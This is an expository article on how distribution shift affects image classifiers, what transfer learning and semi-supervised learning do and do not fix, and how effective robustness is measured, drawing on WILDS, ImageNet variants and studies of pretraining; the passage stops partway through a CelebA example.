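# Transfer learning and semi-supervised learning under changing data: what they fix and what they do not

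## Training data, changing data and two proposed remedies

Transfer learning and semi-supervised learning are two ways of building a machine-learning model when labelled examples (inputs paired with the right answer) are scarce. In transfer learning, developers take a model already trained on other data, usually a much larger body of it, and adapt it to their own task. In semi-supervised learning, they train a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Researchers also propose both methods as remedies for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Such a shift can occur when a model is used in a new hospital or region, or as years pass, and it often makes the model less accurate.

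### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining stained sections of lymph node under a microscope. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned part of this work into a test for image classifiers. They took 50 slide images, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands, and cut them into about 450,000 small patches. Pathologists had already outlined the tumours, so each patch was labelled tumour or normal. The researchers trained the model on patches from three hospitals, used the fourth hospital to choose training settings, and kept the fifth, whose patches looked least like the others, for the final test.

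Over ten training runs, the model correctly classified an average of 93.2% of held-out patches from the three training hospitals, but only 70.3% of those from the fifth. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals. Laboratories dye tissue to make its structure visible, and their protocols differ, so the same kind of tissue comes out in different colours.

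The 93.2% is slightly inflated because the held-out patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches. To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from having no training data from that hospital. The dataset is still used for testing. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, took its hospital shift from *WILDS*.

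*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) calls the distribution that the training data come from the reference distribution, and the one the model is used on the shifted distribution. For the tumour classifier, the three training hospitals define the reference distribution and the fifth hospital defines the shifted one. Researchers in domain adaptation, a branch of transfer learning in which the task stays the same while the data change, call these the source and target distributions.

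### What a guarantee of accuracy covers

Why should good accuracy at three hospitals say anything about a fourth or a fifth? Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees, but they come with a condition. As Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, set it out, the usual guarantee has the form

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\{\,|R_S(h) - R_D(h)| \le \varepsilon\,\} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

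Here $h$ is the model, $S$ is a training sample of $m$ examples, $R_S(h)$ is the model's average error on that sample, and $R_D(h)$ is its expected error on the whole distribution $D$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the two errors lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. More training data allow a smaller $\varepsilon$. But the guarantee assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from $D$, and it covers error only on that same distribution. A million more patches from the three training hospitals would tighten the guarantee for those hospitals, but it still wouldn't apply to the fifth.

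To say something about the fifth hospital, one has to add terms for how far it differs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for yes-or-no classification:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\{\,E_{D_S}|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|,\; E_{D_T}|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|\,\}.$$

The left side is the error on the shifted distribution, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the reference distribution. The term $d_1$ compares only the inputs. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term measures how often $f_S$ and $f_T$, the labelling rules for the reference and shifted distributions, give the same input different labels.

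Suppose that every patch at the fifth hospital had a tint that never occurs at the other three. The set of patches with that tint then has probability 1 at the fifth hospital and 0 at the others, so $d_1$ equals 2 and the bound permits any error rate. Accuracy on the old data then no longer guarantees anything about accuracy on the new data. The model may still do well, since real models often have error rates far below their bounds.

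### How the data can change

The two added terms separate a change in the inputs from a change in how people label them. The standard vocabulary makes a similar cut. Write $x$ for an input (a patch), $y$ for its label (tumour or normal), and $p(x, y)$ for the probability of meeting the two together. One can factor this joint distribution in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

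In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. For example, new staining changes the colours of the patches, but a pathologist would still make the same diagnosis from any given patch.

In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. Koh and colleagues note that some hospitals tend to see older or sicker patients. If tumours are more common at those hospitals but look the same, only the class proportions differ. That difference can still change the best guess for an ambiguous patch. Suppose a patch's appearance is four times as likely in tumour as in normal tissue. If half of all patches contain tumour, the probability that this one does is 80%. If only a tenth do, Bayes' rule gives about 31%, and the better guess is "normal". Their benchmark excludes this effect because they balanced the two classes within every hospital.

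In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Koh and colleagues label a patch as tumour if even one pixel in its central region contains tumour. A hospital that required tumour across half of that region would give some of the same patches the opposite label. Even a model that extracted everything visible in the image could then be wrong by that hospital's standard.

Real shifts combine these. A hospital with its own staining protocol probably has its own mix of patients too, so the three terms are best read as names for components of a change.

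### New inputs and old inputs in new proportions

Another distinction, based on support, matters more for judging the remedies. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if any input from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the reference distribution. Such a shift may change how often inputs occur, or what they occur with, but it introduces no new kinds of input. They call a shift out-of-support if it brings inputs that could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution. Their example is a classifier trained only on daytime photographs and then given photographs taken at night.

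The move to the fifth hospital is an out-of-support shift because its stain is unlike any in the training slides. The model has to extrapolate, and its training labels do not determine how. This may still be covariate shift in the formal sense, since pathologists would read the new patches by the same rule, but the model has no examples of that rule applied to such colours. A change in the share of patients with tumours, by contrast, is an in-support shift.

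In-support shifts can still harm performance, usually because of a spurious correlation, where a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is used on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A model trained on these photographs will probably rely partly on the setting, and will then do badly where the pattern reverses, even though its training data included both animals in both settings.

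Suppose one training hospital stains its slides darker than the rest and also treats mostly advanced cases. Dark patches would then contain tumour more often than pale ones, and a classifier could lower its training error by treating darkness as a sign of cancer. At a hospital that stains everything dark, it would raise false alarms even though its training data included dark slides. The class balancing in *WILDS* prevents this particular shortcut, because each hospital contributes as many normal patches as tumour patches. Staining can cause errors either because a colour was missing from the training data or because it was correlated with tumour there but not at the new hospital.

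The word "reasonably" makes the boundary between these definitions imprecise. Stain colours vary by degrees, and a new hospital's data will usually include some patches that could pass for old ones and some that could not. Cohen-Wang and colleagues concede that purely in-support shifts are hard to find in practice.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The classifier in *WILDS* began with random weights and learned only from lymph-node patches. Transfer learning now commonly adds an earlier stage, called pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large, broad dataset, such as the photographs of ImageNet or the captioned web images of LAION-5B, before adapting it to the task. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in today's large language and image models, which are pretrained on massive, diverse data and then adapted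 to many uses. It still lists distribution shift among the nine areas that affect how dependable these models are.

A pretrained model can be pictured as two parts. The larger part turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, which might represent edges, textures or how crowded the cells are. A small final layer with weights $w$ then turns the features into a prediction. Methods for adapting the model differ in which part they change.

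- Zero-shot use changes neither. Models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, can take a description of the task ("tissue containing tumour") in place of labelled examples.
- Linear probing freezes $\phi$ and trains only a new final layer $w$ on the labelled patches.
- Full fine-tuning continues to train everything, $\phi$ and $w$ together, on the labelled patches.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that full fine-tuning typically gives the best accuracy of the three on the reference distribution. This doesn't establish that it is also the best choice for the fifth hospital, and accuracy on the reference distribution doesn't settle that question for pretraining as a whole either. A better model tends to do better everywhere, so researchers look for effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's reference accuracy would predict.

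The argument for pretraining is that the features a model learns can be reused. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, treated a good feature representation as a crucial factor in carrying a classifier from one distribution to another. A model trained on millions of images with widely varying light and colour may have learned features that respond to shape and texture whatever the tint, and a tumour classifier that starts from those features may work on a stain that was not in its training data. The labelled patches from the three hospitals are then needed only to learn how the features relate to the diagnosis.

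### Learning from unlabelled data

Hospitals have far more unlabelled slides than labelled ones. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) point out that labelling requires painstaking work by expert pathologists, while unlabelled slides accumulate in routine practice. The collection behind the tumour benchmark holds 1,000 slides, of which only 50 have tumour annotations. Sagawa and colleagues used such material to add about 3 million unlabelled patches, with about 1.8 million in total from the three training hospitals and 600,000 from each of the other two.

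Three terms for learning from data like these sound alike, and authors do not always distinguish between them. The terms differ in which data are labelled and where the unlabelled data come from.

| Way of learning | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | At the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised learning | None while the features are learned; labels come in later, to fit the task | Any source, including broad data unrelated to the task | Hide part of a patch and train the model to fill it in |
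| Semi-supervised learning | A few examples | Many examples, by assumption from the same distribution | A few annotated slides from the three training hospitals, and many unannotated ones from the same three |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Examples from the reference distribution | Examples from the shifted distribution | Annotated slides from the three training hospitals, unannotated slides from the fifth |

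In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict one part or view of an input from another, so the training targets come from the data themselves. It is therefore a common method of pretraining, and it can also be combined with the other two. Sagawa and colleagues pretrained models by self-supervision on unlabelled patches from the fifth hospital, then fine-tuned them on labelled patches from three other hospitals. The "unsupervised" in unsupervised domain adaptation refers only to the missing labels at the new hospital.

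Redko and colleagues observe that semi-supervised learning, like ordinary supervised learning, works well only when training and test data follow the same distribution, which is the assumption in the semi-supervised row. More unannotated slides from the three training hospitals can therefore help the model learn about those hospitals, but do not by themselves prepare it for the fifth hospital. For that, the extra data have to come from the new setting, or at least from a wider range of settings than the labelled data. Many methods devised for semi-supervised learning have since been used with such data. In one, the model labels the new patches itself and then trains on those guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if a pathologist had made them.

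Unlabelled data from the new setting may show what has changed. A few thousand slides from the fifth hospital show its range of colours without anyone marking a tumour. A learner could use them to discount differences in staining and keep what the hospitals have in common, but the slides do not include diagnoses.

A classifier may go wrong at the fifth hospital because the stain is new to it, or because it relies on a colour that merely happened to occur with tumours in the training data. The share of patients with tumours may also have changed, or the local pathologists may use different criteria for calling tissue a tumour. Pretraining lets the classifier use what it learned from other data, and unlabelled slides show it what the new hospital's images look like but not which ones contain tumours. Which of these failures does each remedy fix?

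## How robustness to changed data is measured

To test whether pretraining or unlabelled data fixes any of these failures, researchers compare models on shifted data. A model can score higher on a shifted test because it is more accurate in general, even if it is no more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, under 213 test conditions. Earlier work had often called a training method robust because it raised accuracy on some shifted test. Taori and colleagues found that in many cases the method had also raised accuracy on the ordinary test, and that this alone explained the gain.

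### Accuracy, drop and worst group

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the reference test and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate under shift, but A has the smaller drop, 5 points against 14. A hospital that wants the fewest errors on its own slides should pick B. But B's one-point lead under shift is weak evidence that its training method protects against shift, because B was ten points ahead on the reference test.

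The drop in accuracy can also be misleading. A classifier that guesses at random has no drop, and drops tend to shrink as accuracy nears 100%, even if the models are no more robust.

Both figures are averages, and an average can be high even when the model nearly always fails on one group of inputs. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) connects such failures with spurious correlations, and researchers who study these correlations therefore report worst-group accuracy. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of a label and a spurious attribute. By this definition, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' indoor and outdoor cats and dogs form four groups. A classifier that judges only by the setting is right about the 90% of animals photographed in their usual place, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it gets every outdoor cat and every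 indoor dog wrong.

If a shift changes only the proportions of the groups, the new average accuracy is a weighted mean of the same four group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy under this kind of in-support shift, but not when slides have a stain that no training slide had.

### Accuracy on the line

Separating robustness from general skill requires a baseline: the accuracy on changed data that would be expected of a model, given its accuracy on unchanged data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such a baseline using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on changed data against its accuracy on unchanged data. After they rescaled both axes, the points lay close to a straight line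 for many data shifts, across five training datasets.

The rescaling uses the probit function. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is at most $z$. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the $z$ at which that probability equals $p$. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.842 and 90% into 1.282. The probit grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, and a rise from 98% to 99% increases the rescaled value about eleven times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

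Miller and colleagues measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a later reproduction of it. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on the replication ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, scored by accuracy in the worst-performing region. Wildlife photographs from new camera locations gave a looser fit, with one line for models pretrained on ImageNet ($R^2$ of 0.881) and another for models trained from scratch (0.536). In the datasets where Miller and colleagues varied training time, model settings or the amount of data from the reference distribution, training for longer, changing the settings or adding data moved models along the line but not off it.

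Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simplified case. An input from class $y$, which is either $-1$ or $1$, is a list of $d$ numbers equal to $\mu y$ plus normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The probit of its accuracy is then $\theta \cdot \mu / (\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert)$, the signal it picks up divided by the noise. Now let the shift multiply the signal by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and also move the class mean a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy satisfies

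$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers fall close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Lines fitted to real data also need an intercept. The argument requires that $\theta$ carry no information about $\Delta$. Pretraining data may contain such information, and Miller and colleagues note that a pretrained model could then lie above the line.

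### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line. Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - L(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)),$$

where $L$ is the baseline. With probit scaling,

$$L(x) = \Phi\big(m\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b\big),$$

and researchers estimate the slope $m$ and the intercept $b$ from baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard ImageNet models for this, and scaled accuracy with the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has a similar shape to the probit.

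If the line has slope 1 and intercept $-0.589$, a model with 80% reference accuracy has an expected shifted accuracy of 60%. The probit of 0.80 is 0.842, subtracting 0.589 leaves 0.253, and $\Phi(0.253)$ is 0.60. If the model's actual shifted accuracy is 68%, it has 8 points of effective robustness. The table applies the same invented line to models A and B.

| Model | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop (points) | Expected from the line | Effective robustness (points) |
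|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 68% | 12 | 60.0% | +8.0 |
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 60.0% | +15.0 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 75.6% | +0.4 |
| B, guessing on half the inputs | 50% | 43% | 7 | 27.8% | +15.2 |

Model B lies almost exactly on the line. Its 14-point drop is normal for a model at 90%, as a 20-point drop would be at 80%.

The bottom row shows how easily one can inflate effective robustness. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. With ten classes, a guess is right 10% of the time, so a version of B that guesses on half its inputs scores 50% on the original data and 43% on the shifted data. This version is a much worse classifier than B, yet it has 15 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces,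 which here is $-33$ points. They argue that a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to cause errors, fails this test on neighbouring video frames. Its effective robustness on them averaged 6.7 points, but for one common network, ResNet-50, it lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

Pretraining can instead raise accuracy under shift without adding effective robustness. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images, these models beat those trained from scratch on both the reference and the shifted test, but stayed on the same line. A claim that pretraining "improves robustness" can therefore mean either that it raises accuracy under shift or that it adds effective robustness.

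### Shifts where the line breaks or reverses

On the tumour patches from *WILDS*, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained large after they averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship more precise. Without a line, there is no expected score to subtract from a model's actual score. One pretrained model's good result at the new hospital could be luck, so a fair comparison needs many runs with pretraining and many without.

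Models with higher reference accuracy can have lower shifted accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the tumour patches and retrained only the final layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns to some extent. The pattern disappeared when the researchers kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

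They attribute this to spurious correlation, and prove for a simple linear model that adding a spurious feature lowers the reference error and raises the shifted error. A developer who picks the model with the best reference accuracy will therefore discard the ones that would have done best after the shift. This matters for tests of pretraining, which often select models this way.

Spurious features alone may not be enough to reverse the positive relationship between reference and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images whose labels they had made to correlate with the region. With correct labels, reference and shifted accuracy rose together. When they corrupted the training labels with probability 0.5, the relationship turned negative among models that fit every training label, including the wrong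 ones. It stayed positive but was weaker among models that stopped training before that point. All these networks started from ImageNet pretraining, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a positive relationship. More data may not help either, since in a linear simulation with some wrong labels, larger training sets raised reference accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy.

The accompanying proof covers classifiers whose weights on irrelevant features point against the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues draw $\Delta$ at random, which makes that alignment very unlikely. When accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on the original data rises, a pretrained model can look robust merely because its training stopped sooner, so models should be compared after several lengths of training. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions instead of one number.

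Checking whether accuracy follows a line normally requires labels from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measures how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows one with the same slope and intercept, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate accuracy in the new setting. This method fails when there are spurious correlations. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the accuracies then form a moon shape instead of a line, and the agreement rates form another moon above it. An estimate based on agreement would therefore be too high in the cases where a check is most needed.

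### Which test counts as the reference?

Calculating effective robustness requires choosing which accuracy to put on the horizontal axis. For models trained only on ImageNet, this is ImageNet accuracy. The choice is less clear for a zero-shot model such as CLIP, because it was not trained on ImageNet.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of reference test can reverse which models look more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but mostly below them when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model does relatively badly on a reference test that doesn't match its training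 data, so the line gives it a low expected score on the shifted test, and the amount by which it exceeds that score looks like robustness.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both reference accuracies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and fit a plane:

$$L(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(x_2) + b\big),$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit. They trained models on 15 million captioned images from LAION and averaged the results over four shifted tests. With ImageNet as the only reference, these models had 5.96 points of effective robustness. With both references, they had 0.00.

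The gain also shrank for ready-made LAION models that were not used in the fit, from an average of 22.6 points to 1.3. This suggests that the drop is not just a result of adding a second fitted variable, which would absorb some of the difference in any case. On ImageNet-R, a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, 7.5 points of the gain remained.

These results don't change the models' accuracy under shift, so a developer who cares only about a particular shifted test can still gain by choosing a model pretrained on LAION. But the results weaken the claim that such a model generalises unusually well beyond its training data, because much of its apparent robustness comes from measuring it against a dataset it wasn't trained on. Shi and colleagues add that a "shifted" test may be less of a shift for a model whose pretraining data included similar images. Their method also requires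 knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used on large models whose developers keep the training data private.

### Filtered tests and wrong labels

The shifted test can distort the measure, especially when its makers chose images that an existing model got wrong. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends around ResNet-50's accuracy instead of following the expected straight line. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while for more accurate models each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 on ImageNet-A. A strong pretrained model could therefore look remarkably robust on such a test just because it is more accurate than the model used to select the images.

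Filtering for images that a model misclassifies also collects mislabelled images, because a correct prediction on them counts as a mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Half the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and according to a later human relabelling, 32% of the images in that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers across the whole benchmark raised the effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models from $-3.7$ to $+2.1$ points.

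That change of sign is less certain than it looks, because on the half that people had relabelled, the figure rose only from $-12.5$ to $-8.4$. For the other half, Guo used two vision-language models as judges, and an image–text model had proposed some of the candidate labels, which could favour models of the same type. Even so, label errors alone shifted the result by about 4 points on the human-checked half, which is most of the 5.96 points that Shi and colleagues first measured for the LAION models.

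## When pretraining helps: unfamiliar inputs and biased training data

The same pretrained models can have high effective robustness on one shifted test and almost none on another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) fitted a baseline to 78 ImageNet classifiers trained from scratch and compared it with 55 pretrained classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models scored far above the baseline on ImageNet Sketch, which consists of sketches of the ImageNet classes, but none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a close replication of ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale is unlikely to explain the low robustness on ImageNet-V2.

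They explain this with the rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to kinds of input its training data lacked, but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining should therefore help under out-of-support shifts and do little under in-support ones.

### What training leaves of the starting weights

The rule comes from a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, each label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the logistic loss on the reference dataset:

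$$L_{\text{ref}}(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x}\big).$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that all the reference inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions, so the data have no component in some directions. They also assume that the loss has a minimum. This excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because the loss on such data keeps falling as the weights grow.

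Gradient descent starts from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction

$$-\nabla L_{\text{ref}}(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{y\,w \cdot x}}.$$

Every step is a weighted sum of reference inputs, so it lies inside $W_{\text{ref}}$. Training therefore never changes the part of $w_{\text{init}}$ at right angles to that subspace. Inside the subspace the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches it from any start. The learned weights are

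$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the reference data, so pretraining can influence only the second, which is the orthogonal part of the initial weights.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose every reference input has the form $(x_1, 0)$ and training gives a first weight of 2. The second weight keeps its initial value, say $-1$ after a random start and $0$ after pretraining. Both models give the reference input $(1, 0)$ a score of 2. For the new input $(1, 3)$, the randomly initialised model computes $2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 3 = -1$ and predicts the label $-1$, while the pretrained model computes $2 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 3 = 2$ and predicts $1$. If the second coordinate is the tint of a new hospital's stain, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, a model should ignore it, as the pretrained one does.

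Now suppose the first coordinate is a shortcut, such as the indoor or outdoor setting in the photographs of cats and dogs. The weight of 2 then reflects how well the setting predicts the animal in the reference data, and both models learn that weight whatever weights they started from. If the correlation reverses, both make the same mistakes. Similarly, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning updates in language models can't separate what makes a task learnable from what accompanies it in the data.

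Pretraining could also have left a second weight of $-1$, in which case the pretrained model would have been wrong about $(1, 3)$ too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case from Salman and colleagues, in which a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis-ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which doesn't, was highly sensitive to tennis balls. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes the biases that language models bring from pretraining from those that fine-tuning adds.

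The proof covers only the linear model, so whether the rule holds for deep networks is an empirical question. A deep network's loss is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different solutions that fit the reference data equally well. Pretraining also changes the features $\phi(x)$, whereas the linear model's inputs are fixed. Better features might make the animal easier to recognise and so reduce a network's reliance on the setting, even under an in-support shift. An input can also lie in the subspace but outside the support. For instance, $(100, 0)$ lies in the subspace of the example but may be far from any input in the reference data.

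### Four constructed shifts

To test the rule, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. To tint an image, they mixed three parts of each pixel's colour with one part of a tint colour.

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
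| Label shift | One set of 500 classes is four times as common as the other 500 | The proportions are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

For the baseline, they trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, from scratch and tested it at successive points in its training. They then fine-tuned two pretrained networks of the same design, CLIP and AugReg, in several ways. The two tint shifts are the most informative comparison. Their shifted images have the same kind of random tint, so the difference in effective robustness must come from the reference images. Pretraining helped when those images had no tints, but not when their tints were partly tied to the class.

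The results for the in-support shifts depend on how much the model is fine-tuned. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best reference accuracy. With a very low learning rate or only a few passes through the data, a CLIP model that started as a zero-shot classifier kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint, but it was generally less accurate on both tests. This fits the linear model, where the starting weights matter in every direction until training converges.

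They also varied the strength of the bias. Effective robustness stayed near zero in most settings but rose when 90% of the reference images had their class's tint. They suggest that random tints were then so rare that the shift was close to an out-of-support one, and that the pretrained models may have extrapolated better from the few examples available.

### Sorting the images of natural shifts

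Because natural shifts are rarely purely in-support, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of a shifted test, and used its output to estimate how much more likely each image $x$ was under one distribution than under the other:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref} \mid x)}{p(\text{shift} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}.$$

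The last factor corrects for the number of images from each source. An image counted as out-of-support if the ratio was below 0.2. Only 162 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet Sketch were in-support, along with 588 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R and 1,920 of the 10,000 in ImageNet-V2.

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models had much more effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. Out-of-support images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement. The researchers therefore measured each image's difficulty by the share of 77 baseline models that got it wrong, and reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. The gain shrank but was still much larger than on the in-support images. But the in-support sets are small. With 162 images, the standard error of a single model's accuracy can be about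 4 points. Part of that error cancels because the baseline uses the same images, but a small benefit from pretraining on these images could still go unnoticed.

Pretraining hardly helped on ImageNet-V2, even on the four fifths of its images that the procedure put in the out-of-support set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 looks so much like ImageNet that extrapolation isn't the main problem, and that accuracy may fall because more of the images are hard. They found it difficult to see any difference between the in-support and out-of-support images. The sorting classifier may have picked up on details that don't matter for recognising the object. A developer therefore can't conclude that pretraining will help just because new data can be distinguished from old data.

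### Combining pretraining with a remedy for bias

If pretraining doesn't correct biased data, developers need to combine it with a method that does. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested such a combination on satellite images, using a reference set from 2002 to 2012 and a shifted set from 2016 and 2017. A model has to handle both later years and regions with few training images, and they scored each model by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. They compared a baseline of ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch with models that used CLIP pretraining, Deep Feature Reweighting (which retrains the final layer on data balanced across regions), or both.

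Each method gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. Over 64 runs, the images that pretraining usually corrected had little overlap with those that reweighting corrected, and the combination corrected most of both. This is what one would expect if the two methods addressed different failures. However, the researchers retrained the final layer on a labelled validation set from outside the reference distribution, so reweighting could have helped with the change over time as well as with the imbalance between regions.

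In a second test, the researchers gave 80% of the CIFAR-10 reference images a class-specific tint and added a black border to every shifted image, so that each shifted image required both extrapolation and resistance to the shortcut. Pretraining combined with randomly tinted training images gave the highest accuracy under shift, but not the highest effective robustness. The images that the two methods corrected also overlapped more than in the first test.

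Developers can also remove the bias from the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model trained to recognise blond hair can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness, measured here with worst-group accuracy instead of shifted accuracy.

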